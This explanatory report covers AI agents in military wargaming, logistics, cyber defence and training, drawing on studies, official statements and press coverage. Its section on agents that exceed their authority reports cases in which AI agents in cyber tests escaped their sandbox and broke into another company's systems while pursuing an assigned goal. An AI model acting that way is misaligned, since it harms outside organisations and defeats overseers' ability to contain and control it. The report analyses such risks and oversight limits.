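Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can considerably alter the outcome of a wargame. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports a wargame in which two changes each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. One was lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. The other was adding a prompt that asked the model to reflect on de-escalation.

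Nuclear actions fell to zero with the reflection prompt, but they had been only about one in 400 actions, so that result is less informative than the overall drop in violence. The effect of temperature suggests that much of the violence came from answers the model was unlikely to give, which a short test could easily miss.

Rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, can change a model's decisions even when nobody is trying to change the result. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found this in answers that models wrote in their own words, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Jensen and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of crisis prompts, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, a variation that an officer who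 asked only once would not see.

Which state the models advised had a larger effect than the framing. On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The difference between states isn't necessarily a bias, because some countries do threaten early nuclear use.

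A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear answers came mostly from inconsistency. Of its nuclear answers, 78% were to prompts for which it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

### Would a model advise what it plays?

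A model told to play an ambitious premier has a different task from one advising a general. The adviser might have real intelligence reports, legal guidance and instructions to include peaceful options, and the general could reject its advice. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) makes related objections to Payne's study. The scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation, and Payne didn't use the companies' most capable models, which a defence ministry presumably would.

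Those who take the experiments seriously reply that companies already offer such models as planning aids. Drinkall chose his three models because their makers had Pentagon contracts. He also lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that Scale AI adapted for drafting courses of action and analysing adversaries. The objection largely fails for automated wargaming, which the Pentagon wants Thunderforge to do to test courses of action, because a model that plays the enemy there would be doing much the same task as in the experiments.

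The evidence that language models would advise escalation is weaker. Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking models to recommend a course of action to a state. But they warn that multiple-choice questions don't approximate real use, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently. They recommend testing each complete system separately. None of these experiments measured the advice a working planning tool gives officers in a crisis, or how often officers follow it. The results are therefore a good reason to test planning tools for escalation, but they don't show that the tools would recommend it.

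Four of the seven researchers behind the nuclear benchmark work for Scale AI, a contractor on Thunderforge. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The company has an interest in how people judge such systems, but the team has published its scenarios, prompts and answers, so others can check the results.

### What would validate a simulated opponent

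An unrealistic opponent can make a staff choose the wrong plan, even if it never starts a nuclear war. In the earlier river-crossing example, Plan C worked well only if the enemy defended the river, while Plan D worked fairly well whether the enemy defended or withdrew. If a model plays the enemy too aggressively and defends in 90% of games, the staff could wrongly choose Plan C.

| | Real enemy (defends 55% of the time) | Simulated enemy (defends 90% of the time) |
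|---|---|---|
| Plan C succeeds | 53% | 74% |
| Plan D succeeds | 65.5% | 69% |

Plan C would look better in the wargame, even though it is worse against the real enemy. The transcripts could look normal, since every decision to defend could come with a sensible explanation. Garry Brewer and Bruce Blair warned in 1979 that computer simulations could mislead policymakers by failing to capture how complex crises are.

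To validate a model that plays the enemy, a staff would first need to compare it with people, such as experts on that enemy playing the same scenario. The model should produce a similar mix of decisions, including similar disagreements. Jensen and colleagues didn't collect such answers, but they name this as future work. A second test is to change the enemy's doctrine, supplies or commander and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the experts expect. In one check by Jensen and colleagues, 25% of the answers given for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, but mentioning the policy doesn't show that the model would play China realistically.

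The hardest test for a model is predicting what a real opponent will do. Famous crises make poor test cases because their outcomes are in the models' training data. Unpublished records of exercises would be better, though they show how people play rather than how they fight. Nuclear war offers almost no cases for comparison because, as Payne notes, no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use. A military staff could therefore gain some confidence in a model that plays a battalion at a river, but much less in one that plays a nuclear-armed government.

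Matlin argues that no wargame with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence and open to audit by others, that the system is safe for that purpose. For now he would use open-ended games only to stress-test AI agents. If an agent recommends an unprovoked strike in a game, it has a fault that needs investigation even if the scenario is unrealistic, but a hundred games without such a recommendation don't establish that the agent is safe.

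Running the game more often doesn't solve the problem. If the simulated enemy defended in 90% of 1,000 games, the usual margin of error would be about two percentage points, but that margin applies only to the model's behaviour, and the real figure in the example is 55%. All the runs share the same training and briefing, so they aren't 1,000 independent estimates of what the enemy would do. Jensen and colleagues guard against a similar mistake by treating each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis. Repeated runs can still show how stable a model is and reveal rare, dangerous choices. Using models from several companies would add some variety, but they also share many errors, so a staff would still want an officer who has studied the enemy to play some of the games.

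## Supply, maintenance and transport

A force needs enough fuel, ammunition and working vehicles to carry out a plan. Providing these is called sustainment, and it follows a cycle. Planners forecast what units will use, check stock and predict which equipment will break. They then order what is missing, choose a route for it and confirm that it arrived. The confirmation updates the stock record used in the next forecast, so an error in it carries over into the next cycle.

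### What an agent adds

Forecasting and optimisation programs have handled much of this cycle for decades. As in planning, a language model is a poor substitute for these programs, but an agent can handle the steps between them. A Marine planner who wants to know whether a deployed unit has what it needs must query several databases and combine the answers in a spreadsheet, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). An agent could run the queries, pass the numbers to a forecasting program and draft the order. It could also read text that the older software can't use, such as a mechanic's note about a noisy pump or a supplier's email about a late shipment.

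Much ordering of supplies is already automated. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys and stores most of the US forces' consumable supplies, handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, wants fewer of these orders to need fixing by a person. Agents might suit that work, but for its main investments the agency has preferred deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input.

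The word "agent" can also mislead here. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already run autonomously at the agency. The agency itself has described nearly 200 automations as robotic process automation, which normally means software that repeats fixed steps a clerk would otherwise perform. It estimates that they save 300,000 hours of work a year. Because the two counts are so close, many of the "agents" may be the older programs under a new name.

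### When to reorder

A depot should order new stock before the shelf is empty, because delivery takes time. The standard formula is:

reorder point = mean daily demand × lead time + z × daily standard deviation × √lead time

Suppose a depot issues an average of 100 fuel filters a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and delivery takes nine days. With a safety factor z of 1.65, the stock will last until delivery about 95% of the time, if demand follows a bell curve and each day's demand is independent of the last. The reorder point is 100 × 9 + 1.65 × 20 × √9, or 999 filters, of which 900 cover expected demand and 99 are safety stock.

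The table shows what happens if the depot orders at that point and one of the inputs is wrong.

| Situation | Stock lasts | Delivery takes | Days without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are correct | 10 days | 9 days | 0 |
| Delivery is slower than recorded | 10 days | 16 days | 6 |
| The record shows 300 filters that aren't there | 7 days | 9 days | 2 |
| Demand doubles | 5 days | 9 days | 4 |

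With the correct lead time of 16 days, the reorder point would have been 1,732. An agent that retrieved the old figure would make the same mistake as a clerk who used it, but it could prevent the shortage if it found the supplier's email and recalculated.

Uncertainty about delivery matters more in this example than uncertainty about demand. If the lead time averages nine days with a standard deviation of three, the standard deviation of demand over the lead time rises from 20 × √9, or 60, to √(9 × 20² + 100² × 3²), or about 306. The reorder point then rises to about 1,405, and the safety stock becomes five times as large.

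The formula works best for items that units use steadily, but demand for many military items isn't steady. In *Transforming defense logistics planning*, Bella (2026) writes that 80% of the DLA's five million items average zero demands a year, and that 70% of those it stocks take more than six months to arrive. For a part that nobody ordered last year, the formula gives a reorder point of zero, even if a helicopter can't fly without it. Whether to stock one depends on how much the helicopter matters, which past orders don't measure.

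### Projects and published results

The US Army's main effort is Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence), which grew out of an exercise with technology executives in September 2025. One of its three teams works on supply, starting at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama. The US Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* (2026) describes a planned agent that would predict maintenance needs and have parts ready before equipment fails.

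The team first has to build a digital twin of the depot, a computer model that reflects its current stock and work. Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reported in April that many depots still use outdated manual processes and that the Army expected full capability within a year. The article's only result comes from the budget team, whose tool took minutes to gather information that had taken three people about two weeks. ARIA's supply agent is therefore closer to a proposal than a pilot.

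Even less is known about LOGIX, an agent for GCSS-MC, the U.S. Marine Corps' logistics system. The Corps gave it a 20-minute slot at its March 2026 workshop and called it a "role-based agent", which suggests that its answers or permissions depend on whether the user is, say, a mechanic or a supply clerk. Without published results, outsiders can't judge how well it works or whether units use it.

The Army's AI-Assisted Maintenance program is further along. Soldiers ask it how to repair equipment, and it finds the relevant passage in a technical manual. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that about 4,000 users have given feedback and that the system covers 200 to 250 manuals, out of thousands. An early version invented many answers, so the developers made the AI navigate the manuals and quote from them. Supervisors check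 the faults that soldiers report, and supply clerks order the parts. Predicting equipment failures remains a goal.

The company Tagup makes the most specific claims, about its planning platform **Manifest**. It says Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of materiel handled by 30% in Marine medical logistics, without harming readiness. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, which is trying the platform for a whole region, told Defense One only that it "is testing" whether such a tool can do in hours what now takes days.

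An earlier article in the Marine Corps Gazette (2024), written with a Tagup employee, gave a similar 30% figure, but it came from simulations. The article also reports a real forecast, in which the software predicted in July that new sets of medical supplies would be about 80% complete. By mid-November they were about 84% complete. The forecast was close, but sailors and Marines had worked hard to fill the sets in the meantime, so the outcome doesn't measure the forecast alone.

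The best public measurements come from the US Defense Logistics Agency and concern machine learning rather than agents. According to Bella, the agency's published demand forecasts are three percentage points less accurate than repeating past demand, which would be 50% accurate. In a simulation on 50,000 items, a combination of machine-learning methods raised accuracy by 3.5%. Another model, trained on ten years of purchases, is estimated to reduce the average error in delivery times by 32 days. In March 2025 planners used it to change 165,000 recorded lead times, with exceptions where colleagues objected. These results are mostly estimates and simulations, so they don't yet show that units wait less for parts.

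Predictive maintenance shows how long such projects can take. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that twenty years later the services still didn't regularly replace parts based on forecasts. By January 2026 only the Navy had met GAO's recommendations to set measurable goals and monitor the results, so the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force can't easily show whether a new agent improves on what they had. Comparable figures from British or NATO forces are hard to find.

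### Wrong records and panic orders

An agent's only information about stock is what the database records. Those records become inaccurate when a clerk enters the wrong quantity, a unit takes parts without logging them or the network fails. GCSS-MC was built for a constant, fast connection, and the U.S. Marine Corps has a separate version that stores data during an outage and synchronises it later. Until the data is synchronised, two units' agents could each plan to use the same last pallet of batteries. Counting the stock more often would help. *Sustainment vision becoming an operational reality* (Crockett, 2026) reports that an Army app called ParaLine cut the time needed for an equipment inventory by 80% in a test with an armoured brigade. ParaLine isn't an agent, but it could improve an agent's accuracy more than a better language model would.

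Several agents together can also create a shortage or a glut. Suppose a battalion orders 100 shells, and the agents at three successive headquarters each add a 20% safety margin. The factory receives an order for 173, although the battalion's needs haven't changed. Planners call this growth in demand swings the bullwhip effect. An agent can make it worse by failing to count what it has already ordered. If it compares only the filters on the shelf with the reorder point, it will place a new order on each of the nine days before the first delivery.

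Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested language models in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. The best group of agents had average costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams playing under the same conditions.

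However, the agents were less reliable than their average results suggest. With many earlier models, total costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of the mean, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Even when customer demand was the same in every run, the agents' orders differed, and the differences were larger nearer the factory. Sampling several answers from the model didn't remove the problem. Further training on the costs of the whole supply chain helped most, and a fixed budget for each agent also prevented some of the largest orders. The worst runs matter more to an army than they would in a classroom, because an army can't average its results over 30 runs.

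Sharing data along the chain should reduce the bullwhip effect too. If the DLA sees one order for 130 items each quarter, it can't tell that soldiers use a steady ten a week. The Army now shares data on the parts it uses for the Bradley, an armoured vehicle. In simulations, this raised forecast accuracy by 8% for fast-moving items, but almost 80% of items showed no improvement. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an older experiment with human players in which sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect but did not eliminate it.

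### Savings, reserves and the choice of operations

Software that minimises cost tends to treat unused stock as waste, but forces need some of that stock as a reserve in war. The 99 spare filters in the example are only one day's supply, which covers ordinary variation in demand but is far too little if fighting doubles it. A model trained on peacetime data, which contain few such surges, may recommend cutting the reserve further.

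Commanders already have to decide whether logistics software should maximise savings or readiness. Mata, Zhao and Polera (2025) report in *Collaborating With Universities and Small Business Innovation Research* that Manifest cut operating costs at a Marine medical supply company by more than 20%, and that the same tools could instead have raised readiness by up to 13%. The unit chose to deal with budget cuts first. Polera works for Tagup, which develops Manifest, so the figures need independent confirmation. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) is moving towards a "just enough" model of logistics, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Troop Support Teams Pitch AI, Digital Workforce Concepts*. Many lead times are longer than six months, so the agency would have trouble rebuilding a reserve after a war had started.

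Supply decisions can also rule out operations before a commander considers them. Suppose a supply agent moves 40 of a brigade's 60 trucks to a southern depot because most of last month's demand came from there. A week later, the commander asks for ways to attack in the north. The planning agent finds only 20 trucks nearby and drops every option that needs more. Both agents did their tasks correctly, but together they reduced the commander's options for attacking in the north.

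Forecasts of readiness can have a similar effect. The Army's Weapon System 360 combines data on supplies, repair parts and factory capacity to project how ready each unit will be, according to DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026). If the software wrongly projects that a battalion will be short of engines, planners may never consider sending it. A planning tool could reduce this risk by listing options that fail only for lack of supplies, with the cost and time needed to make them possible. The projections also need protection, because an enemy who obtained them would learn which units are weak.

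### Which actions can be automatic

Spending one minute checking each of the Defense Logistics Agency's 10,000 daily orders would take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. Most of these checks would be a waste of time, since a mistake such as ordering an extra box of filters does little harm. The case for human approval is stronger when an action is hard to reverse, takes something from another unit or affects many later orders.

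| Action | Could it be automatic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft an order | Yes | Nothing moves until a clerk submits it |
| Order a cheap part with steady demand | Yes, within a limit | A mistake costs some money and shelf space |
| Change lead times for thousands of items | No | One error would alter every later order |
| Cancel an order or dispose of surplus stock | Usually not | Replacing the items could take months |
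| Divert scarce ammunition or medical stock | No | Another unit loses what it may need to fight or treat its wounded |

Changing a lead time can do more damage than placing a bad order, because the ordering software will apply the new figure automatically. A person can't check 165,000 changes one by one, so planners could approve the method, inspect the largest changes and a random sample of the rest, and keep the old values in case they need to restore them.

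A spending limit should cover the whole group of agents, because ten agents that may each spend $10,000 a day can together spend $100,000. It should also count related orders together, so that an agent cannot avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. The budget in the Beer Game blocked any order above it, but in a war an unusually large order may be the right response to an attack. A military system should therefore pass such an order to a supply officer quickly instead of rejecting it.

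An officer deciding whether to move scarce stock needs to know who would go without. If an agent proposes sending a field hospital's last 50 units of blood to a unit expecting heavy casualties, its request should state what the hospital would have left, when its next delivery is due and how reliable that date is. Roberts told an industry forum that AI should be a "decision enabler, not a decision maker", as Mahoney (2026) reports in *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*. He also warned that an enemy could disable such tools by cutting their connections, so supply staffs would still need to be able to allocate blood, fuel and shells without them.

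## Cyber defence

A headquarters that loses its network also loses its supply databases, its shared map and its AI agents. Network defence is one of the areas of command where US officials have come closest to letting agents act before a person approves. Officials expect attackers to move faster than people can respond, and many defensive actions are easy to reverse. But an agent could mistake ordinary activity for an attack and cut its own side off from the network.

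### The defensive cycle

Computers automatically keep logs of who signed in, which programs ran and which addresses they contacted. Suppose a laptop in a brigade's supply section starts sending large files at 2 a.m. to an address it has never contacted. An intruder may be stealing data, or someone may have installed a new backup program. The table shows one cautious way to divide the response between agents and people.

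| Step | What an agent could do alone | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Gather and sort records from every machine | A missing log hides the intruder from every later step |
| Detect | Raise an alarm about the unusual traffic | A missed attack, or analysts' time spent on a harmless event |
| Investigate | Check whether other machines contacted the same address, and report | A wrong account of the attack leads to the wrong response |
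| Contain | Block the address, or isolate one ordinary laptop | The headquarters loses contact with its units |
| Repair | Write a patch and test it on a copy of the system | A faulty patch stops every machine that installs it |
| Restore | Find a clean backup and check it | An old backup erases the day's deliveries from the stock records |

An agent that collects, detects or investigates does nothing but read data and write reports, so its mistakes do no harm until someone acts on them. It can also save a lot of time. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a project in which AI tools found an enemy's hidden control channel in DNS traffic, the lookups that turn internet names into numerical addresses. The Army says the search took minutes instead of days.

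A mistake in containment can do sudden damage. Isolating a machine cuts it off from the rest of the network. If the intruder's traffic passed through the server that checks everyone's passwords, an agent might isolate that server instead of the compromised laptop and lock out the whole headquarters. Hull (2026), in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, writes that commanders can't move, supply or fight at speed if someone disrupts the networks that control airfields or support medical care. Hull is describing what an enemy could do, but a defender's own agent could cause the same disruption.

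### A thousand false alarms

Attacks on a network are so rare that most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. For example, a network might record one million events, of which ten are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would then raise about 1,000 false alarms and about 10 correct ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
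| Attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Only about ten of the roughly 1,010 alarms, or 1%, are real. A detector that caught every attack would hardly change this, since it would catch only 0.1 more attacks on average. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless events, there would be ten false alarms and about half of all alarms would be real.

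A false alarm sent to an analyst wastes a few minutes. Checking 1,010 alarms at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, but the network would keep running. If each alarm instead isolated a machine for half an hour, the 1,000 false ones would take machines offline for a total of 500 hours. Busy servers would probably be affected most, because they produce more events and so more false alarms, and they are also the machines a headquarters most needs.

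Official figures usually give only the detection rate. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said its monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In the example, that would mean finding nine of the ten attacks. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody outside the Army can tell whether the platform's alarms are reliable enough to trigger action.

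An investigating agent could help by checking each alarm before anyone acts on it. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about ten false and nine real alarms would remain, so about half would be real. However, like any checking agent, it will add little if it uses the same model and logs as the detector.

### When an agent should act without asking

Whether an agent should isolate a machine at once depends on how likely an attack is and on what each possible mistake would cost. Let *D* be the damage an intruder would do while the agent waits for a person, and *C* the cost of isolating the machine wrongly. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, waiting costs *p* × *D* on average and acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The agent should therefore act when

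*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose *D* is 20 for both the supply laptop and the headquarters' main server. The harm from wrongly isolating the machine is 1 for the laptop, because one clerk has to wait, and 80 for the server. The agent should then isolate the laptop if the probability of an attack is above 5%, but the server only if it is above 80%. A raw alarm, at 1%, justifies isolating neither. An alarm that the investigation has not ruled out, at about 50%, justifies isolating the laptop but not the server.

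The formula also shows how a faster human response can replace automatic action. If a duty officer could answer in two minutes instead of twenty, *D* might fall from 20 to 2, and the threshold for the laptop would rise from 5% to 33%. The calculation depends on an accurate probability, however, and a detector that overstates its confidence would isolate too many machines.

The Army wants thresholds of this kind in Project Griffin, its plan for agents that respond to attacks on its part of the Pentagon's network. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* says the system should isolate machines or block malicious traffic automatically, and record every action in a service ticket. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* adds that administrators must be able to adjust the confidence thresholds, stop pending actions with a "master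 kill switch" and reverse commands with an "undo" function. Even if administrators undo an isolation, the headquarters may have missed an order while its server was disconnected.

Griffin is still at an early stage. More than 100 companies applied, and in October Pugh expected to announce the first two awards within days. MeriTalk reports that the awards cover the "take action" part of the system, which is meant to respond within limits set by a human operator.

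Officials also disagree somewhat about how soon agents should act alone. In AFCEA's *DISA & Cyber Defense Command Leverage AI Capabilities*, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, gave the modest example that AI might block a suspicious web address where this wouldn't affect operations, and people could reverse the block later. Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, wants to automate 75% to 80% of a cyber defender's daily work, but he said in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* that the Defense Department isn't ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale. He proposes that people first approve each response rule an AI system writes, and later let some rules take effect automatically.

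### Army Cyber Command's agents

The pilot at Army Cyber Command is the best-documented US use of agents for cyber defence, although nearly everything known about it comes from the command's leader, Lieutenant General Eubank. He set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to build the agents. Each agent has a work role, the Army's term for a defined cyber job such as data engineer or host analyst. By August the command had 17 agentic elements searching the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Eubank said the command had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost.

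An agent must qualify for its job before its first mission, under standards similar to those for people, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. This gives supervisors a familiar way to limit what an agent may do. Passing is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a soldier, because AI models are so unevenly reliable.

The agents work first in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network, and then on the Army's own network. In October Eubank said the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders and help local staff defend their systems.

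A governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised, according to Ceder, a reporter at Military Times. His account doesn't name the board's members or give its criteria. People were still checking all the agents' work in October, so the board had apparently not yet allowed any agent to work unsupervised. Eubank described the check as a daily meeting between the agents and the human team, so people may be reviewing each day's work afterwards rather than approving each action in advance.

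Eubank said that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That is about 90 times faster, so a reviewer working at the officer's pace could not keep up, and reviewers presumably check only samples or conclusions. According to MeriTalk, Captain Hetrick of the GenAI Task Force said that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. Both figures come from the officers in charge and lack error rates, and Hetrick's comes without a description of the workflow.

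AI funding at US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for all the services, lags behind the command's ambitions. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the command first had money specifically for AI programmes in 2026. One project gets $5 million from a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to SC Media's *US Cyber Command launches AI cyber ops project*. The project prepares labelled data in standard formats, which developers need before they can train or test a detector. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told senators that many of the command's AI pilots already affect operations, but he gave no measurements.

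### Evidence from competitions and auditors

Competitions provide better evidence about some steps, because the organisers know where the flaws and attackers are. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

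These are strong results for the repair step, but they are combined totals from several systems, so a headquarters that bought only one should expect less. The systems also worked on source code, where a patch can be tested before anyone installs it. They were not tested in a working headquarters, where they could disrupt operations.

The CAGE Challenge, a series of contests organised by researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, is closer to live defence because programs must defend a simulated network. In the second contest, a program lost ten points each turn that the attacker disrupted the main operational server, and one point each time the program restored a machine, because restoring it interrupts its users. The scoring therefore counted outages caused by the defending program, which detection rates leave out. But the simulated network had only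 about a dozen machines, and a program trained on these penalties might behave badly at a headquarters with other priorities.

There is even less evidence for agents built on language models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI, so claims that one agent defends better than another are hard to check. GAO lists 16 options for policymakers but does not present them as recommendations. They include human authorisation for AI actions with serious consequences and a simpler fallback, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, for when the AI fails.

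### Agents that exceed their authority

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents had left the environments meant to contain them and broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Just Security, a law and national security website, the agents were pursuing a narrow evaluation task. OpenAI hadn't intended the attack and had tried to confine them to a sandbox. An agent can pursue its assigned goal by unauthorised means.

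The incidents took place during tests of cyber skills, so they don't show how often a defensive agent would exceed its limits. A defensive agent would also need less ingenuity to do harm than OpenAI's agents, which had to break out. An agent in Project Griffin, for example, would already have permission to isolate machines and block traffic. Edacheril Mathew, the chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that about 600 organisations connect to the intelligence agencies' main top-secret network and that, without clear limits, one system's actions could spread to all of them (ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*).

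According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said in October that none of his command's agents "have strayed to this point". He credited a tight framework of limits, which he intends to loosen as the agents improve. This record is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what the agents would do with more freedom, so each expansion would need its own tests.

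Army Cyber Command is also seeking an offensive agent, under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents the command sent to potential contractors, asking for agents that could move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets. The project page requires the agents to work with "minimal human oversight" (Help Net Security, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*), whereas Griffin requires a kill switch and a record of every action. Mistakes would also be harder to correct on someone else's network. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether such an agent might damage an American water utility on the way to its target (Tom's Hardware, *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*). The command didn't answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.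 The project is at an early stage, and no working tool is publicly known.

### Speed against self-inflicted outages

Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, argues that defences must be as fast as attacks. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, he says AI agents have cut the time needed to study a target and write attack code from months or years to minutes and seconds. This work happens mostly before an intruder enters the network, so the increase in speed is a strong argument for finding and patching flaws faster, but a weaker one for letting an agent isolate machines without human approval.

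The argument for automatic containment depends largely on how quickly an intruder spreads and how many attacks arrive at once. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an April 2026 exercise at the Pentagon, set in a future Pacific crisis, in which an enemy's AI launched constant, changing attacks faster than human defenders could respond. The scenario is plausible, but it assumed that people would be too slow, so the exercise isn't evidence that they are. Many of the participants, who included Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike, also sell security products.

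Recent attacks give some support to both sides. GAO describes a June 2026 case in which attackers used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and make it harder to detect. Defenders could hardly match that many trials by hand. But in February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Better passwords and a second check would probably have stopped that attack without any agent.

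In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Few cyberattacks have caused an outage that large. The cause was a programming error, not an AI agent, but the outage shows how one mistake can affect every machine running the same software. An agent deployed across the Army's network could likewise repeat one mistake on hundreds of machines and isolate them all, and an enemy who learned its rules could provoke it to do so.

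Limiting the total number of machines an agent can isolate without approval would reduce this risk. An agent might be allowed to isolate up to ten ordinary laptops an hour at one site, but need approval before isolating more or acting on a server. The limit would slow the response to a large attack, so a duty officer would need the authority to lift it within minutes. Even that would be too slow for attacks that spread in seconds, so the commander would have to decide in advance which machines the agent may isolate.

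A list made in advance can go out of date because the importance of a machine changes with the operation. The supply section's laptop is usually an ordinary machine, but if a clerk is using it to direct a fuel convoy over a damaged bridge, isolating it could leave the drivers without instructions. The cyber team may not know about the convoy, so operations officers would have to update the list whenever the plan changes.

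## Training and exercises

A staff learns to keep up with changes of plan by practising, first at school and then in exercises. AI agents could take four roles in this training. In an exercise about crossing a river, an agent could write the scenario, including the orders and the enemy's forces. It could play the enemy commander or the villagers near the ford. It could tutor a new supply officer who keeps getting the convoy's fuel wrong. Afterwards, it could go through the records and explain why the crossing failed. An officer who learns something false in an exercise may act on it years later, when nobody will connect the mistake with the exercise. Training is therefore a less safe place to start using agents than it looks, even though an error in an exercise rarely hurts anyone at the time.

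### Writing a scenario

Scenario writers at the US Army's staff college begin with what students should learn, such as how to cross a river. They choose the students' unit, add the units around it, design an enemy, find a suitable river on the map and invent the events that led to war. Then they write all the orders and intelligence summaries, and revise them whenever doctrine or equipment changes.

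*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system for generating scenarios. The team comes from the University of Southern California and the staff college, and the Army sponsored the project. The researchers divide a scenario into colour-coded blocks of information. People decide the purple blocks, with a model suggesting options. A model drafts the orange blocks and a person checks them. The model writes the green blocks by itself, on the assumption that the earlier blocks are correct.

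They tried the system on an existing exercise in which students act as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked as follows:

1. The inputs are the units' tasks and last known positions, a map of the terrain and obstacles, and a table of planned responses to events.
2. An orchestrator questions helper agents, each of which searches only its own part of this material.
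3. A map agent draws a simple picture with only the relevant routes, obstacles and units. Descriptions in words had led the models to confuse directions, and full maps had overwhelmed them with detail.
4. The orchestrator picks a route, which may not be the shortest if another is safer from ambush, and estimates where the unit will be on, say, the third day of a five-day move.
5. The orchestrator can go back and repeat a step if the result looks inconsistent. The estimated positions are an orange block, so an expert should then approve or correct them.
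6. The orchestrator turns the positions and tasks into the paragraph of the corps order that describes how units move and attack. This is a green block.

To evaluate the system, Hans and colleagues printed one generated paragraph next to the one a human expert had written. They conclude that the example shows the method's "feasibility and accuracy", but they give no scores, and no students used the text.

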